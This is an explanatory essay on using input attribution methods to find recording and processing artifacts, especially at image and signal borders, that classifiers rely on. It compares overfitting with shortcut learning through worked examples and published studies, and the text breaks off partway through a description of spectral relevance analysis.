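# Using input attribution to find artifacts a classifier relies on, and whether removing them reduces overfitting

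## What does it mean for a classifier to rely on an artifact?

Input attribution methods score each part of an input by how much it matters to a trained model's output. The parts might be pixels in a photograph, moments in a recording or wavelengths in a spectrum. Researchers often use the scores to look for artifacts, which are patterns that come from how someone recorded or processed the data rather than from the thing the model should recognise. Examples include a ruler beside a mole and the jolt at the start of a filtered recording. Artifacts often sit at the borders of images and the ends of recordings. When the scores are high there, a natural response is input pruning, which means permanently removing the region and retraining the model in the hope of better results on new data. Whether to expect an improvement depends on what was wrong with the model, and "overfitting" can refer to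 two quite different faults.

A classifier assigns an input to a category. *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates* (Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi, 2014) describes it as a set of measured variables plus a rule that turns their values into a label. The rule comes from training data, a set of examples with known labels. A classifier's accuracy matters on examples not used in training, because getting the training examples right proves little. Most practitioners set aside some of their data at the start for this purpose, which the machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) discusses as the holdout method.

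Data set aside in this way are a fresh sample only of the collection they came from, so measuring accuracy on them is a same-source test. A new-source test uses data from another site, device or period, where an artifact's link with the label may be absent or reversed. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) write in *Model validation in machine learning* that data from several medical centres cannot support a claim about a new centre unless whole centres are kept out of training.

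### Two faults under one name

Suppose a laboratory wants to tell ill people from healthy ones using a recorded trace of 100 points. The true signal lies between points 31 and 70, where an ill person's trace runs 0.2 units higher. Every point also carries random noise with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the points outside that range carry only noise. A simple classifier weights each point by the difference at that point between the average ill trace and the average healthy trace in the training data. It then adds up the weighted values of a new trace and picks the group whose average total is nearer. With unlimited training data, this rule is right 74% of the time, which is the best any rule can do with such a faint signal.

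Now suppose the laboratory has only 20 ill and 20 healthy traces, all from one machine. Chance makes the two averages differ even at the sixty points where the groups have no real difference, and the rule puts weight on those differences too. It classifies about 96% of the training traces correctly, but only about 59% of new traces from the same machine. This gap is overfitting in the strict sense, which means fitting chance patterns in the training sample. A test on new traces from the same source reveals it because those patterns do not recur there.

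The test data must not be used at any stage of training, including feature selection. Baygin and colleagues constructed a teaching example from 60 random labels and 10,000 random features. Selecting the best features using all 60 labels gave a test accuracy of 93.3%, while selecting them afresh within each training portion gave 51.7%, about the same as guessing.

In the second case, the laboratory has many thousands of traces, so the chance differences average out. But it recorded the ill people on a ward machine and the healthy people on another. The ward machine adds an offset of 1 unit to the last five points, which is no larger than the ordinary noise at a single point, so nobody would spot it by eye in one trace. The rule now gives each of the last five points five times the weight of a point in the middle. It scores 90% on both the training data and the same-source test. The two scores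 match, so nothing looks wrong, except that 90% seems too high when the illness itself supports only 74%.

At a clinic with a single machine that adds no offset, accuracy drops to 58%. The rule still correctly classifies 90% of healthy people there, but only a quarter of ill people. At a clinic that uses the two machines the other way round, accuracy is 25%, far worse than guessing.

| Training collection | Training data | Same-source test | New source, no offset | New source, machines swapped |
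|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 traces, one machine | 96% | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Many thousands of traces, two machines | 90% | 90% | 58% | 25% |

The offset is an artifact and a spurious feature, which is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data through a link that may not hold elsewhere. A decision rule built on a spurious feature is a shortcut. Many researchers instead call it a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioner's face.

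Artifacts and spurious features overlap but are not the same. If both machines added the same offset, it would be an artifact that predicts nothing. A feature can also be spurious without being an artifact. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, uses the running example of a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds by the water behind them. The water is not an artifact of any instrument, because waterbirds really do spend more time near water. The survey calls such links world-induced, and it calls links sampling-induced if they arise from how people gathered or measured the data. The two-machine offset is sampling-induced.

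Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, also distinguish overfitting features, which work on the training data but fail on held-out data from the same distribution, from shortcut features, which work on both but fail on data that differ systematically. They trained a small network on pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer indicated the shape. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, add that lower test accuracy reveals overfitting, whereas a model that relies on a statistically valid but meaningless pattern can score highly on the benchmark.

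In 2014, Soneson and colleagues simulated a situation much like the invented laboratory, using real gene-expression measurements and four standard classifiers. They assigned samples to two groups at random, so there were no real genetic differences between the groups to find, and then added a batch effect, a technical difference between two processing runs. When each run contained only one group, cross-validation (repeated testing on different splits of data from the same source) gave an error rate of 0, but the error on independent data was about 50%. When both groups were spread evenly over the two runs, the cross-validation estimate was nearly unbiased, so the harm came from the pairing of run with group, not from the batch effect itself.

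In another constructed example from Baygin and colleagues, three centres use different devices. A classifier scores 93.0% in mixed-centre testing, but 89%, 80% and 61% when each centre is held out in turn. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports the same pattern in neural networks. Networks trained on images with a highly predictive texture scored well on matched test images but often failed when the texture was missing or indicated the wrong class. Degrading the images did not reliably help as long as the texture still predicted the label.

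*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives two main reasons why a model would rely on a spurious feature when the true signal is also available. Training tends to settle on whatever is easier to learn, and it favours the spurious feature when the relevant ones are noisier. The second reason applies here, because training selects features only by how well they separate the groups. The offset in five points does this with 87% accuracy on its own, against 74% for the forty points of real signal.

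Someone with only the numbers could not tell whether the ward machine or the illness raises the last five points. That information has to come from outside the collection, from an engineer or a new-source test. *When no answer is better than a wrong answer* (2025) argues that in brain-imaging studies that pool data, the usual methods for finding and removing batch effects cannot detect the confounding when the groups barely overlap, so they often add or remove effects wrongly.

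A model can carry information about an artifact without using it, and a method for detecting reliance has to distinguish the two. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, makes this point about scanner and hospital identity and reports an experiment by Zhang on UNI, a model for microscope images of tissue. Filtering UNI's internal features cut the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but cut the AUC for disease only from 0.982 to 0.961. UNI's features had encoded the hospital, but the diagnosis hardly depended on that information.

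### Why artifacts gather at the edges

Instruments are least reliable at the limits of their range. Leon, Fabelo and colleagues (2021), in *VNIR–NIR hyperspectral imaging fusion targeting intraoperative brain cancer detection*, used two cameras that record hundreds of wavelengths at each pixel. One nominally covers 400 to 1,000 nanometres and the other 900 to 1,700. After measuring how unstable the outer bands were, they kept only 435 to 901 from the first and 956 to 1,638 from the second. The infrared spectra in *Mid- and far-infrared data for the analysis of Australian plant exudates* were also trimmed at the ends, because the background intensity there approached zero, beyond what the detector could handle. Two instruments of the same model may degrade differently at these limits, so the last few points of a spectrum can differ depending on which machine recorded it.

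Processing a signal can also create artifacts. A filter computes each output value from the signal around it, and part of that signal is missing at the first and last samples. *WTools* (Ferrari, Filippin and colleagues, 2025) describes the effect for wavelet analysis, which measures how strongly each frequency is present in a brain recording over time. The abrupt start and stop of a segment act like large changes in the signal and distort the results near both ends, most of all at low frequencies. As a rule of thumb, the extra signal needed on each side is 2,000 milliseconds divided by the lowest frequency in hertz, so an analysis that begins at 5 hertz needs 400 milliseconds. *MEG/EEG Group Analysis With Brainstorm* removes 300 milliseconds from each end of every 1,700-millisecond segment after filtering.

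Cropping and padding also leave traces. Models usually need inputs of one fixed size, so software crops larger images or pads smaller ones with a constant value. The width of the padding depends on the image's original size, which can depend on the device. Lihacova, Bondarenko and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Class CNN for Classification of Multispectral and Autofluorescence Skin Lesion Clinical Images*, collected pictures with successive versions of a home-built camera, which produced three image sizes with different proportions. They rescaled the pictures, but if they had padded them to a square instead, each version of the camera would have had its own border.

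Other artifacts are things people add, such as rulers, coloured stickers and black frames. These tend to appear beside the subject, because people avoid covering it, and the subject is usually in the middle. *Centered Masking for Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) notes that photographers avoid placing the subject at the edge and that later cropping centres it further. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) measured where labelled objects appear in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and found them concentrated around the centre and rarely in the corners. An artifact in a corner therefore has little true signal on top of it to blur it, much as the offset in the invented trace overlaps only with noise.

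Some edge effects arise inside the network. Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image and commonly surround it with zeros so that the filters fit at the border. *Mind the Pad* (2020) shows that this zero padding causes line-shaped distortions that build up in the deeper layers; padding with a mirror image of the content reduces them. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) found that the zeros also give the network information about position in the image, and that boundary effects reach every region of the input. Geirhos and colleagues wrote in a footnote to the stars-and-moons study that a convolutional network by design could not take the location shortcut, but zero padding makes location available to it.

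### The claim under examination

The claim is both that attribution reveals that a model relies on an artifact and that pruning the region makes the model generalise better. Lihacova and colleagues state the common reading clearly. They check their skin-lesion classifiers with saliency maps, which are attribution scores drawn as an image. If the highlights move from the lesion to "markers, corners, hair", they count the network as overfitted. To fix this, they suggest cropping the markers out of the images or dropping those images.

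The word covers different situations in their two examples. In the public ISIC archive of skin images, coloured markers appear in about 200 pictures, all of harmless moles. A network that uses the marker has found a shortcut, and it would score higher for it on test images from the same source. In the researchers' collection, every picture contains a black marker for aligning the images, whatever the diagnosis. When the maps of one large network often highlighted that marker, the researchers again interpreted this as overfitting. But a marker that is unrelated to the diagnosis cannot provide a shortcut. Weight on it may reflect chance patterns or a harmless use as a reference point. The drop in the network's F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) from 0.618 on training data to 0.559 on test data is better evidence of overfitting, and it can be seen without a map.

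*Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) lists earlier medical-imaging papers that took clean saliency maps as a sign of a sound model. Viviano and colleagues began with the same assumption but came to doubt it after finding no strong link between better maps and better generalisation. They also describe a model that "overfits" to a confounder, so this loose use of the word is not limited to researchers who trust the maps.

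In the invented trace, each weight shows how sensitive the classifier is to that point. The weights near the ends are high in both cases, so high values there are consistent with either fault. With thousands of traces from two machines, the last five points have a weight of 1, compared with 0.2 in the middle. With 40 traces from one machine, an empty point typically gets a weight of about 0.3 by chance, which is also more than the true signal warrants.

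For the small one-machine collection, pruning all sixty empty points raises same-source accuracy from about 59% to about 63%. For the large two-machine collection, pruning the last five points brings accuracy to 74% on every test, which is 16 percentage points higher at the clinic without the offset and 16 lower on the same-source test. A laboratory that ran only the same-source test would conclude that pruning had damaged its classifier, and would probably put the five points back.

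## How does one measure which inputs a classifier is sensitive to?

In the invented laboratory, the classifier was a list of weights, and each weight showed how strongly it reacted to one point of the trace. A deep neural network has no such list, because the effect of one pixel on its output depends on all the other pixels. The usual substitute is a derivative. A network computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. If S is the score for one class and xᵢ is the value of input i, the sensitivity of S to that input is the partial derivative ∂S/∂xᵢ, which is the change in S per unit of change in xᵢ, for a very small change with all other inputs fixed.

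Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified this measure by starting with a linear score, S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, in which the size of wᵢ shows how much pixel i matters. A deep network's score is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one image, and that function's weights are the score's partial derivatives with respect to the pixels. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, computes them all in a single backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute values, kept the largest value across the three colour channels at each pixel, and plotted the result as a saliency map. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still gives this definition and notes that raw maps tend to be noisy.

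### From one map to a profile

A sensitivity map describes one input, but an edge effect is a regularity across many inputs, so finding one requires averaging over inputs. Averaging the signed derivatives doesn't work, because positive and negative values cancel. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a network that recognises balls. Brightening a pixel on the ball raises the score if the ball is white on a dark background, and lowers it if the ball is dark on a bright background. If the derivative is +3 in half the images and −3 in the other half, the average is 0, although the score is highly sensitive to that pixel in every image.

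The standard remedy is to square the derivatives, average them over the N examples and take the square root:

profileᵢ = √[ (1/N) Σₙ (∂S/∂xᵢ at example n)² ]

Averaging the absolute values also works, and is less affected by a few very large derivatives. Both methods give one number per input position, which one can plot along the recording or across the image. For the two-machine collection of traces, the profile is the size of each weight, and it peaks at the last five points.

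Averaging attributions by position makes sense only if a position means the same thing in every example. Lelièvre and Chen (2024), in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, point out that this holds for brain scans aligned to a common map, but not for photographs, where a cat can appear anywhere. Borders are an exception because they are in the same place in every photograph, so the average can still show that a network reacts to them, even though it can't locate the cat.

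### Sensitivity as a way to drop inputs

These averages are older than deep learning. Zurada (1994) wanted smaller networks for modelling chip manufacturing, and *Neural Networks Modeling for Yield Enhancement in Semiconductor Manufacturing* includes an appended paper, written with Aleksander Malinowski and Ian Cloete, on choosing which inputs to delete. They defined sensitivity as the same partial derivative and proposed summarising it over the training set by its root mean square, mean absolute value or maximum. Kusy and Kowalski still used the root mean square in 2016, in *Modification of the Probabilistic Neural Network with the Use of Sensitivity Analysis*. The maximum helps keep inputs that matter in only a few examples from being deleted, but a few unclear examples can inflate it. The same trade-off applies to artifacts, since a coloured marker that appears in 200 of many thousands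 of pictures may barely affect an average.

The pruning rule was to sort the inputs by sensitivity, find the largest gap in the sorted list, delete everything below it and retrain. In the first experiment, a network had four inputs and two outputs, and the fourth input affected neither output. Its sensitivity fell towards zero during training. Without this input, the network reached the same training error in fewer cycles. When the researchers deleted an input that the outputs did depend on, the error stuck at about 0.25, against a target of 0.001. In a second experiment, with 20 inputs and noisier data, two inputs with a real but weak influence ranked below some inputs that had no link to the outputs. Zurada reported faster training, but did not report higher accuracy on held-out data.

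Engelbrecht, Cloete and Zurada (1995) returned to the subject a year later in *Determining the Significance of Input Parameters using Sensitivity Analysis*, and others have since modified the method. In *Artificial Neural Network Pruning to Extract Knowledge*, Mirkes (2020) multiplies the derivative of the training loss by the input's value to estimate how much the loss would change if that input became zero. He also recommends averaging over several passes through the training data, because the derivative can change greatly from one pass to the next.

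In *Data-driven Feature Sampling for Deep Hyperspectral Classification and Segmentation*, Severa, Timlin and colleagues (2017) ranked 512 wavelengths by a cruder measure, the sum of the absolute weights leading out of each input. They repeatedly removed the lowest-ranked wavelength, retraining whenever accuracy dropped by more than half a percentage point. About 90% of the wavelengths were unnecessary for classifying held-out pixels from the images used for training. However, the wavelengths removed and the order of removal could differ between runs.

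Zurada, Mirkes, and Severa and colleagues all deleted the inputs with the lowest sensitivity scores. To find artifacts, one uses the same scores but looks for inputs whose sensitivity is high where it should be low. The older use requires only the scores and a retrained network to check them, but finding artifacts also requires knowing where the real signal lies, which derivatives can't show.

### Scaled sensitivity

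A derivative gives the change in the score per unit of input, so it depends on the unit. Recording a voltage in millivolts instead of volts makes the derivative a thousand times smaller without changing the model's behavior. The derivative also doesn't account for how much an input varies. An input with a large derivative may hardly vary, in which case it rarely affects a decision.

Scaled sensitivity corrects for both by multiplying the sensitivity by the input's standard deviation. It shows how far the score moves when the input moves by a typical amount. Take a linear score with five inputs, of which the fifth lies at the edge:

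| Input | Weight (sensitivity) | Standard deviation | Scaled sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 5 (edge) | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The edge input has by far the largest raw gradient. After scaling, it drops to joint third, with less than a fifth of the influence of input 3. Someone who looked only at the raw gradients would have reported an edge effect, even though the edge input barely affects the output.

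Zurada made a similar correction with the range of each input, its maximum minus its minimum, but a single outlier can change the range greatly. If the edge input normally stays between −0.3 and 0.3 and the detector once gives a false reading of 5, the range jumps from 0.6 to 5.3, while the standard deviation over 10,000 examples rises only from 0.10 to about 0.11. Many practitioners avoid the need for a correction by dividing each input by its standard deviation before training, since the derivative with respect to the rescaled input is already the scaled sensitivity. If they divide the whole image by a single number instead, the correction is still necessary.

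A real shortcut still shows up after scaling. In the two-machine collection, the offset makes the last five points vary slightly more than the others, so their scaled sensitivity is about 1.1, compared with 0.2 in the middle.

### What would change the output, and what produced it

A classifier's sensitivity to an input is how its output would change if that input changed, as distinct from how much the input contributed to the current output. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the difference with a network that detects cars. Sensitivity concerns the question "what makes this image more/less a car?" rather than what makes it a car.

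Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use an investment example to show the difference between how sensitive an output is to an input and how much that input contributed to it. Two investments return a total of 1.05 times the amount put into the first plus 10 times the amount put into the second. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar should compare the derivatives, 1.05 and 10, and choose the second. But if the investor had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first produced $105,000 of the $115,000 total. Ranking the investments by contribution therefore reverses the ranking by derivative, though both rankings are correct.

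An artifact's contribution to the score can also differ from the score's sensitivity to it. Suppose a network has learned to associate a bright sticker in the corner of a picture with harmless moles. In a picture without a sticker, the corner contributes little, but sensitivity there may be high because adding a bright patch would change the score. If the sticker is present, the corner may contribute a lot while its sensitivity is close to zero, because the score has levelled off and making the sticker slightly brighter barely changes it. Measuring both therefore lowers the risk of missing the sticker.

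### Six other attribution methods

Researchers have proposed many refinements of the raw gradient. In the table, x is the input and S(x) is the class score.

| Method | Score for input i |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ |
| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα, with x′ a baseline input |
| SmoothGrad | (1/n) Σₖ ∂S(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ, with εₖ random noise |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Rᵢ = Σₖ Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ, applied from the output layer down |
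| Occlusion | S(x) − S(x with region i replaced) |
| Grad-CAM | positive part of Σₖ cₖAₖ at location i, with cₖ the average of ∂S/∂Aₖ over the map Aₖ |

Gradient times input estimates each input's contribution instead of the classifier's sensitivity to it. For a linear score, it gives exactly the amount that each input adds to the total. However, an input of zero always gets an attribution of zero. As Smilkov and colleagues note, if zero stands for black, the method can never highlight a black ball on a white background. It also can't highlight a black frame or a border of zero padding, which are among the artifacts one would most like to find.

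Integrated gradients can measure an input's contribution even where the classifier's score has leveled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-input network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the output of 1 is due entirely to the input. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′, an uninformative input such as a black image, to the real input x, then multiplies the average by x − x′. In the example, this attributes the full output of 1 to the input. In general, the attributions add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. The calculation takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations per input.

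The weakness of integrated gradients is that its results depend on the baseline. Any pixel that matches the baseline gets an attribution of zero, so a black baseline hides a black frame, just as gradient times input does. Lelièvre and Chen prefer to average over baselines drawn at random from the dataset, because all zeros is not a natural resting state for something like brain activity. This also helps with frames, because it compares a framed picture with unframed ones. The straight path from baseline to input is also a choice. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths keep completeness but may treat interchangeable inputs differently.

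SmoothGrad makes maps less speckled by averaging the maps from about 50 copies of an image, each with random noise added. Smilkov and colleagues designed it this way because they found that the derivative at a pixel can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person. They chose the noise level by eye, which is the weak point, and thought 10% to 20% of the image's range of values looked best. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) explains that taking a gradient exaggerates rapid fluctuations in the model's response and adding noise damps them, so each noise level brings out a different part of what the model does. With squared gradients, changing the level can even reverse which of two pixels ranks higher. The paper proposes a way to set the level from the model itself. It also gives a theoretical reason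 for preferring squared gradients to signed ones, since signed values from different noise levels can cancel.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a classifier's output score among its inputs. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) start with the output score and pass it backwards one layer at a time. They divide the relevance Rₖ of each unit k among the units that feed it, in proportion to each feeding unit's activation aᵢ times the connecting weight wᵢₖ. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Many ways of dividing the relevance meet this condition, and Bach and colleagues acknowledge that different solutions are admissible. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* describes one rule for the last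 layers of a network and another for its convolutional layers. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks can receive different LRP scores even if they give the same output for every input.

Ancona and colleagues proved that the basic version of LRP equals gradient times input in networks that use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so in those networks it also misses black borders. They also proved that gradient times input, integrated gradients, basic LRP and single-input occlusion all agree for a linear model with a zero baseline. Any disagreement between these methods comes from the curvature of the model's response and from interactions between inputs.

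Occlusion needs no derivatives. One replaces a region with grey or zero, runs the model again and records how far the score falls. This measures an effect directly, but the answer depends on the size of the region. When Ancona and colleagues slid grey squares over a photograph, only the larger squares produced a map focused on the main subject. If several patches carry the same information, removing one of them may change nothing. Occlusion is also slow, since every region requires another run. (Carter and colleagues approached the problem from the other side, by looking for small sets of pixels that are sufficient for a confident prediction.)

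Grad-CAM works on the feature maps Aₖ inside a convolutional network, usually those of the last convolutional layer. It weights each map by its average gradient, adds the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. *Introduction to Computer Vision* recommends it because these maps carry more information about the class than single pixels do. However, the result is only as fine as the layer it comes from, so a frame a few pixels wide can blend into whatever lies next to it.

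### Adding up a region

A per-input score can understate an artifact that moves many inputs at once. In the two-machine collection, the ward machine raises the last five points together, by 1 unit each. Each has a weight of 1, so they add 5 to the classifier's score. The real signal raises forty points by 0.2 units each, at a weight of 0.2, and adds 1.6. The last five points therefore produce 76% of the difference between the groups' average scores, although they make up 5% of the trace.

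Lelièvre and Chen generalize this sum. They multiply each input's integrated-gradients score by the difference between the example's true label and the average label, then average over the dataset. After division by the standard deviations of the output and the label, the scores of all inputs add up to the correlation between the model's output and the true label. A region's score is the sum of its inputs' scores. With equal numbers of ill and healthy people, the correlation in the two-machine collection is 0.79. The last five points account for 0.60 of that and the true signal for 0.19.

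Computing this measure on both training and held-out data can distinguish a shortcut from overfitting. In the small one-machine collection, the sixty empty points account for about half of the difference between the groups' scores on the training traces. On new traces from the same machine, they account for none of it on average, because the chance patterns in the training traces are gone. In the two-machine collection, the last five points account for 76% of the difference on both training and new traces. The plain gradient can't show this distinction, because its profile for this linear classifier is identical on training and held-out data.

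### The procedure

A search for suspect regions then goes as follows.

1. Train the classifier and keep back some data that played no part in training. If it is affordable, train several copies from different random starting points, since Severa and colleagues found that the ranking of inputs varies between runs.

2. Compute the attribution for each held-out input. The gradient of the correct class's score is the cheapest start. Add integrated gradients, with baselines drawn from the data, to catch scores that have levelled off.

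3. Average the squared gradients by position, take the square root and multiply by each position's standard deviation. Do this separately for each class, because an artifact tied to one class, such as the coloured markers on harmless moles, may fade in an average over all of them.

4. Mark where the signal should be, and do it before looking at the profile. Ancona and colleagues warn that people favour maps that match their expectations. Then compare the totals inside and outside the marked region. For photographs in which the object moves about, Montavon and colleagues describe a version that adds up the relevance inside a box drawn around the object in each image and compares it with the rest.

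5. List the regions outside the mark whose scores are high for their size. For each one, note the classes and recording devices involved, and whether the score persists across the retrained copies. These are suspects only, because a high score can be a false alarm or belong to a suppressor, an input that helps the model subtract noise from another.

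## What artifacts have been found at the borders of images?

Researchers have found image classifiers responding to copyright tags, padding, rulers and plain background at the borders of pictures. In some cases they only located the region that mattered, while in others they also edited it to see whether the prediction changed. A change is much stronger evidence that the classifier relied on that region.

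### Pixels that are enough on their own

Carter and colleagues looked for sufficient input subsets, the smallest sets of pixels that let a network recognise an image. Let f(x) be the network's probability for its predicted class on image x. A set of pixels S is sufficient at a threshold τ if f(x_S) ≥ τ, where x_S keeps the pixels in S and replaces the rest with the dataset's average colour. The set should also be minimal, meaning that removing any pixel from S would bring f(x_S) below τ.

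The original search tries masking each remaining pixel, removes the one whose masking lowers the probability least, and repeats until no pixels are left. It then puts pixels back in the reverse order of their removal until the probability reaches τ. This is practical for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. An ImageNet picture has 89,401 pixels at the size used here, so the same search would take about 4 billion runs of the network per picture.

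Carter and colleagues therefore introduced a faster version, the batched gradient search. It uses a mask M, with 0 for each visible pixel and 1 for each hidden one, and computes the derivative of f(x ⊙ (1 − M)) with respect to every entry of M in a single backward pass (⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel). By the chain rule, the derivative for a visible pixel is −xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is gradient times input with the sign reversed. The search hides the 100 pixels with the largest values, since hiding those should lower f the least, then recomputes the derivatives and repeats. It needs about 900 steps per picture. The derivatives only approximate the effect of hiding a pixel, so the final subset may be larger than necessary, but the program checks that it reaches τ.

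They applied this search to Inception v3, a 2016 network, with a threshold of 90%. On average, 9% of an ImageNet picture was enough, with class averages ranging from 1.1% for bearskin hats to 40% for English foxhounds. Across 1,000 validation images, the sufficient pixels were concentrated along the borders, although the labelled object is usually near the centre. For a pizza, the subset lay mostly on the rim of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, it was sky. Like the water behind the waterbirds, plates and sky are possible spurious features but not artifacts.

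On CIFAR-10, three networks kept almost all their accuracy when they saw only 5% of each test image, about 51 pixels. ResNet18, for example, scored 94.8%, compared with 95.2% on whole images. Four volunteers, who had seen no training examples, looked at 100 of these reduced images and got 19% right. Guessing would give 10%, and people score about 94% on the full images.

### Are the patterns really in the data?

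To rule out the possibility that networks were simply overconfident about odd inputs, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the retained pixels and tested them on the retained pixels of held-out images. A new Inception v3 reached 71.4% top-1 accuracy from 10% of each ImageNet image, compared with 77.2% for the standard network on whole images. They concluded that the patterns are real regularities in the benchmark. Learning them is not overfitting in the narrow sense, because they carry over to test images from the same source.

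Some of the paper's other results weaken this conclusion. An Inception v3 trained on a random 10% of the pixels reached 64.5% accuracy. Its top-five accuracy was slightly higher than that of the network trained on selected pixels (85.4% against 83.7%). A small random sample of pixels evidently preserves much of a large photograph, so high accuracy from 10% of the pixels doesn't imply that the ones the search chose are unusual. The random control was much weaker on CIFAR-10, at 50% to 54%.

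The CIFAR-10 results have a different problem. In this table, each network learned from the 5% of pixels that one of the three networks had selected:

| Network being trained | Whole images | Pixels chosen by ResNet20 | Pixels chosen by ResNet18 | Pixels chosen by VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 94.9% | 92.1% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.5% | 94.9% | 92.6% |

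The score depends almost entirely on which network selected the pixels, and hardly at all on which network was trained on them. ResNet20 scores 92.5% on whole images but 94.9% on the small fraction of pixels that ResNet18 selected. The extra accuracy most likely comes from the selection itself. ResNet18 selected the pixels from each whole test image that best supported its own prediction, so the selection can reveal that prediction. Carter and colleagues interpret the same scores as evidence that the patterns don't depend on the network that found them. But when they tested other networks trained on whole images, including a second ResNet18, on one ResNet18's pixels, accuracy was only 26% to 29%.

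The ImageNet map comes only from the batched gradient search, so its border pattern may be partly due to the method. When Carter and colleagues ran that search on CIFAR-10, they got maps concentrated at the edges, unlike those from the original search. The original search did place ResNet20's pixels along the bottom edge, but they suspected that this came from how the program broke ties between pixels that made no difference to the output. When they added a tiny amount of random noise to break the ties, the pixels gathered nearer the centre.

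They answer that every subset passed the check against τ, so the maps correctly show what is sufficient. But one picture can contain many sufficient subsets, and the search returns just one. On ImageNet, it often removed the most salient pixels first. A network may use the pizza whenever it is visible and still recognise the scene from the plate once the pizza is gone. The ImageNet result therefore shows that border pixels can support a confident decision. Showing that the network depends on them in a normal picture would require hiding the border and leaving the rest visible.

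### Input dropout

Carter and colleagues also tried to make networks depend less on a few pixels. With input dropout, they set a random fifth of the pixels to zero in every training and test image. They also tried averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks. Both changes made the sufficient subsets larger, which they regard as a sign of improvement, since people find larger subsets easier to recognise. The accuracies for ResNet18 were:

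| Version | Same-source test | Same test images, corrupted | Newly collected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 75.1% | 88.9% |
| Input dropout | 94.2% | 80.4% | 86.3% |
| Five standard networks averaged | 96.1% | 77.0% | 90.3% |

Input dropout lowered accuracy by 1 percentage point on the same-source test and raised it by about 5 on corrupted images, which are copies of the test images with added noise, blur and similar damage. That gain may have little to do with spurious features, because a network trained on images with missing pixels should handle noise better anyway. On the 2,000 newly collected images, which other researchers later drew from the same parent repository as CIFAR-10, dropout lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, and the other two networks also lost accuracy. Averaging five networks improved accuracy on all three tests.

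### A copyright tag and a strip of padding

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found border artifacts that anyone can recognise once they are pointed out. They compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of texture and applies a linear rule to the summaries. The other was a deep network pretrained on ImageNet. They were almost equally good at finding horses, with the Fisher vector classifier reaching an average precision of 80.5% and the deep network 81.6%.

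Layer-wise relevance propagation placed the deep network's relevance on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was strongest on a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag, and many of those came from the same online collection. Apparently nobody had noticed the tag in the years that researchers had used the benchmark.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the picture a horse. These edits show directly that the classifier relied on the tag, though only in a few examples. Across the test set, it also detected a clearly larger share of the horses in tagged pictures than in untagged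 ones.

They describe the classifier as having "overfitted" the dataset, but it had learned a shortcut, since the tag also appears in the test images. The classifier's design probably encouraged this, because it summarizes eight areas separately (the whole picture, three strips and four quarters), which lets the linear rule give weight to one corner. The deep network, by contrast, had already learned what horse-like animals look like from a larger and more varied collection of images.

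Inspecting maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, which groups similar maps. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute a relevance map for every image of a class.

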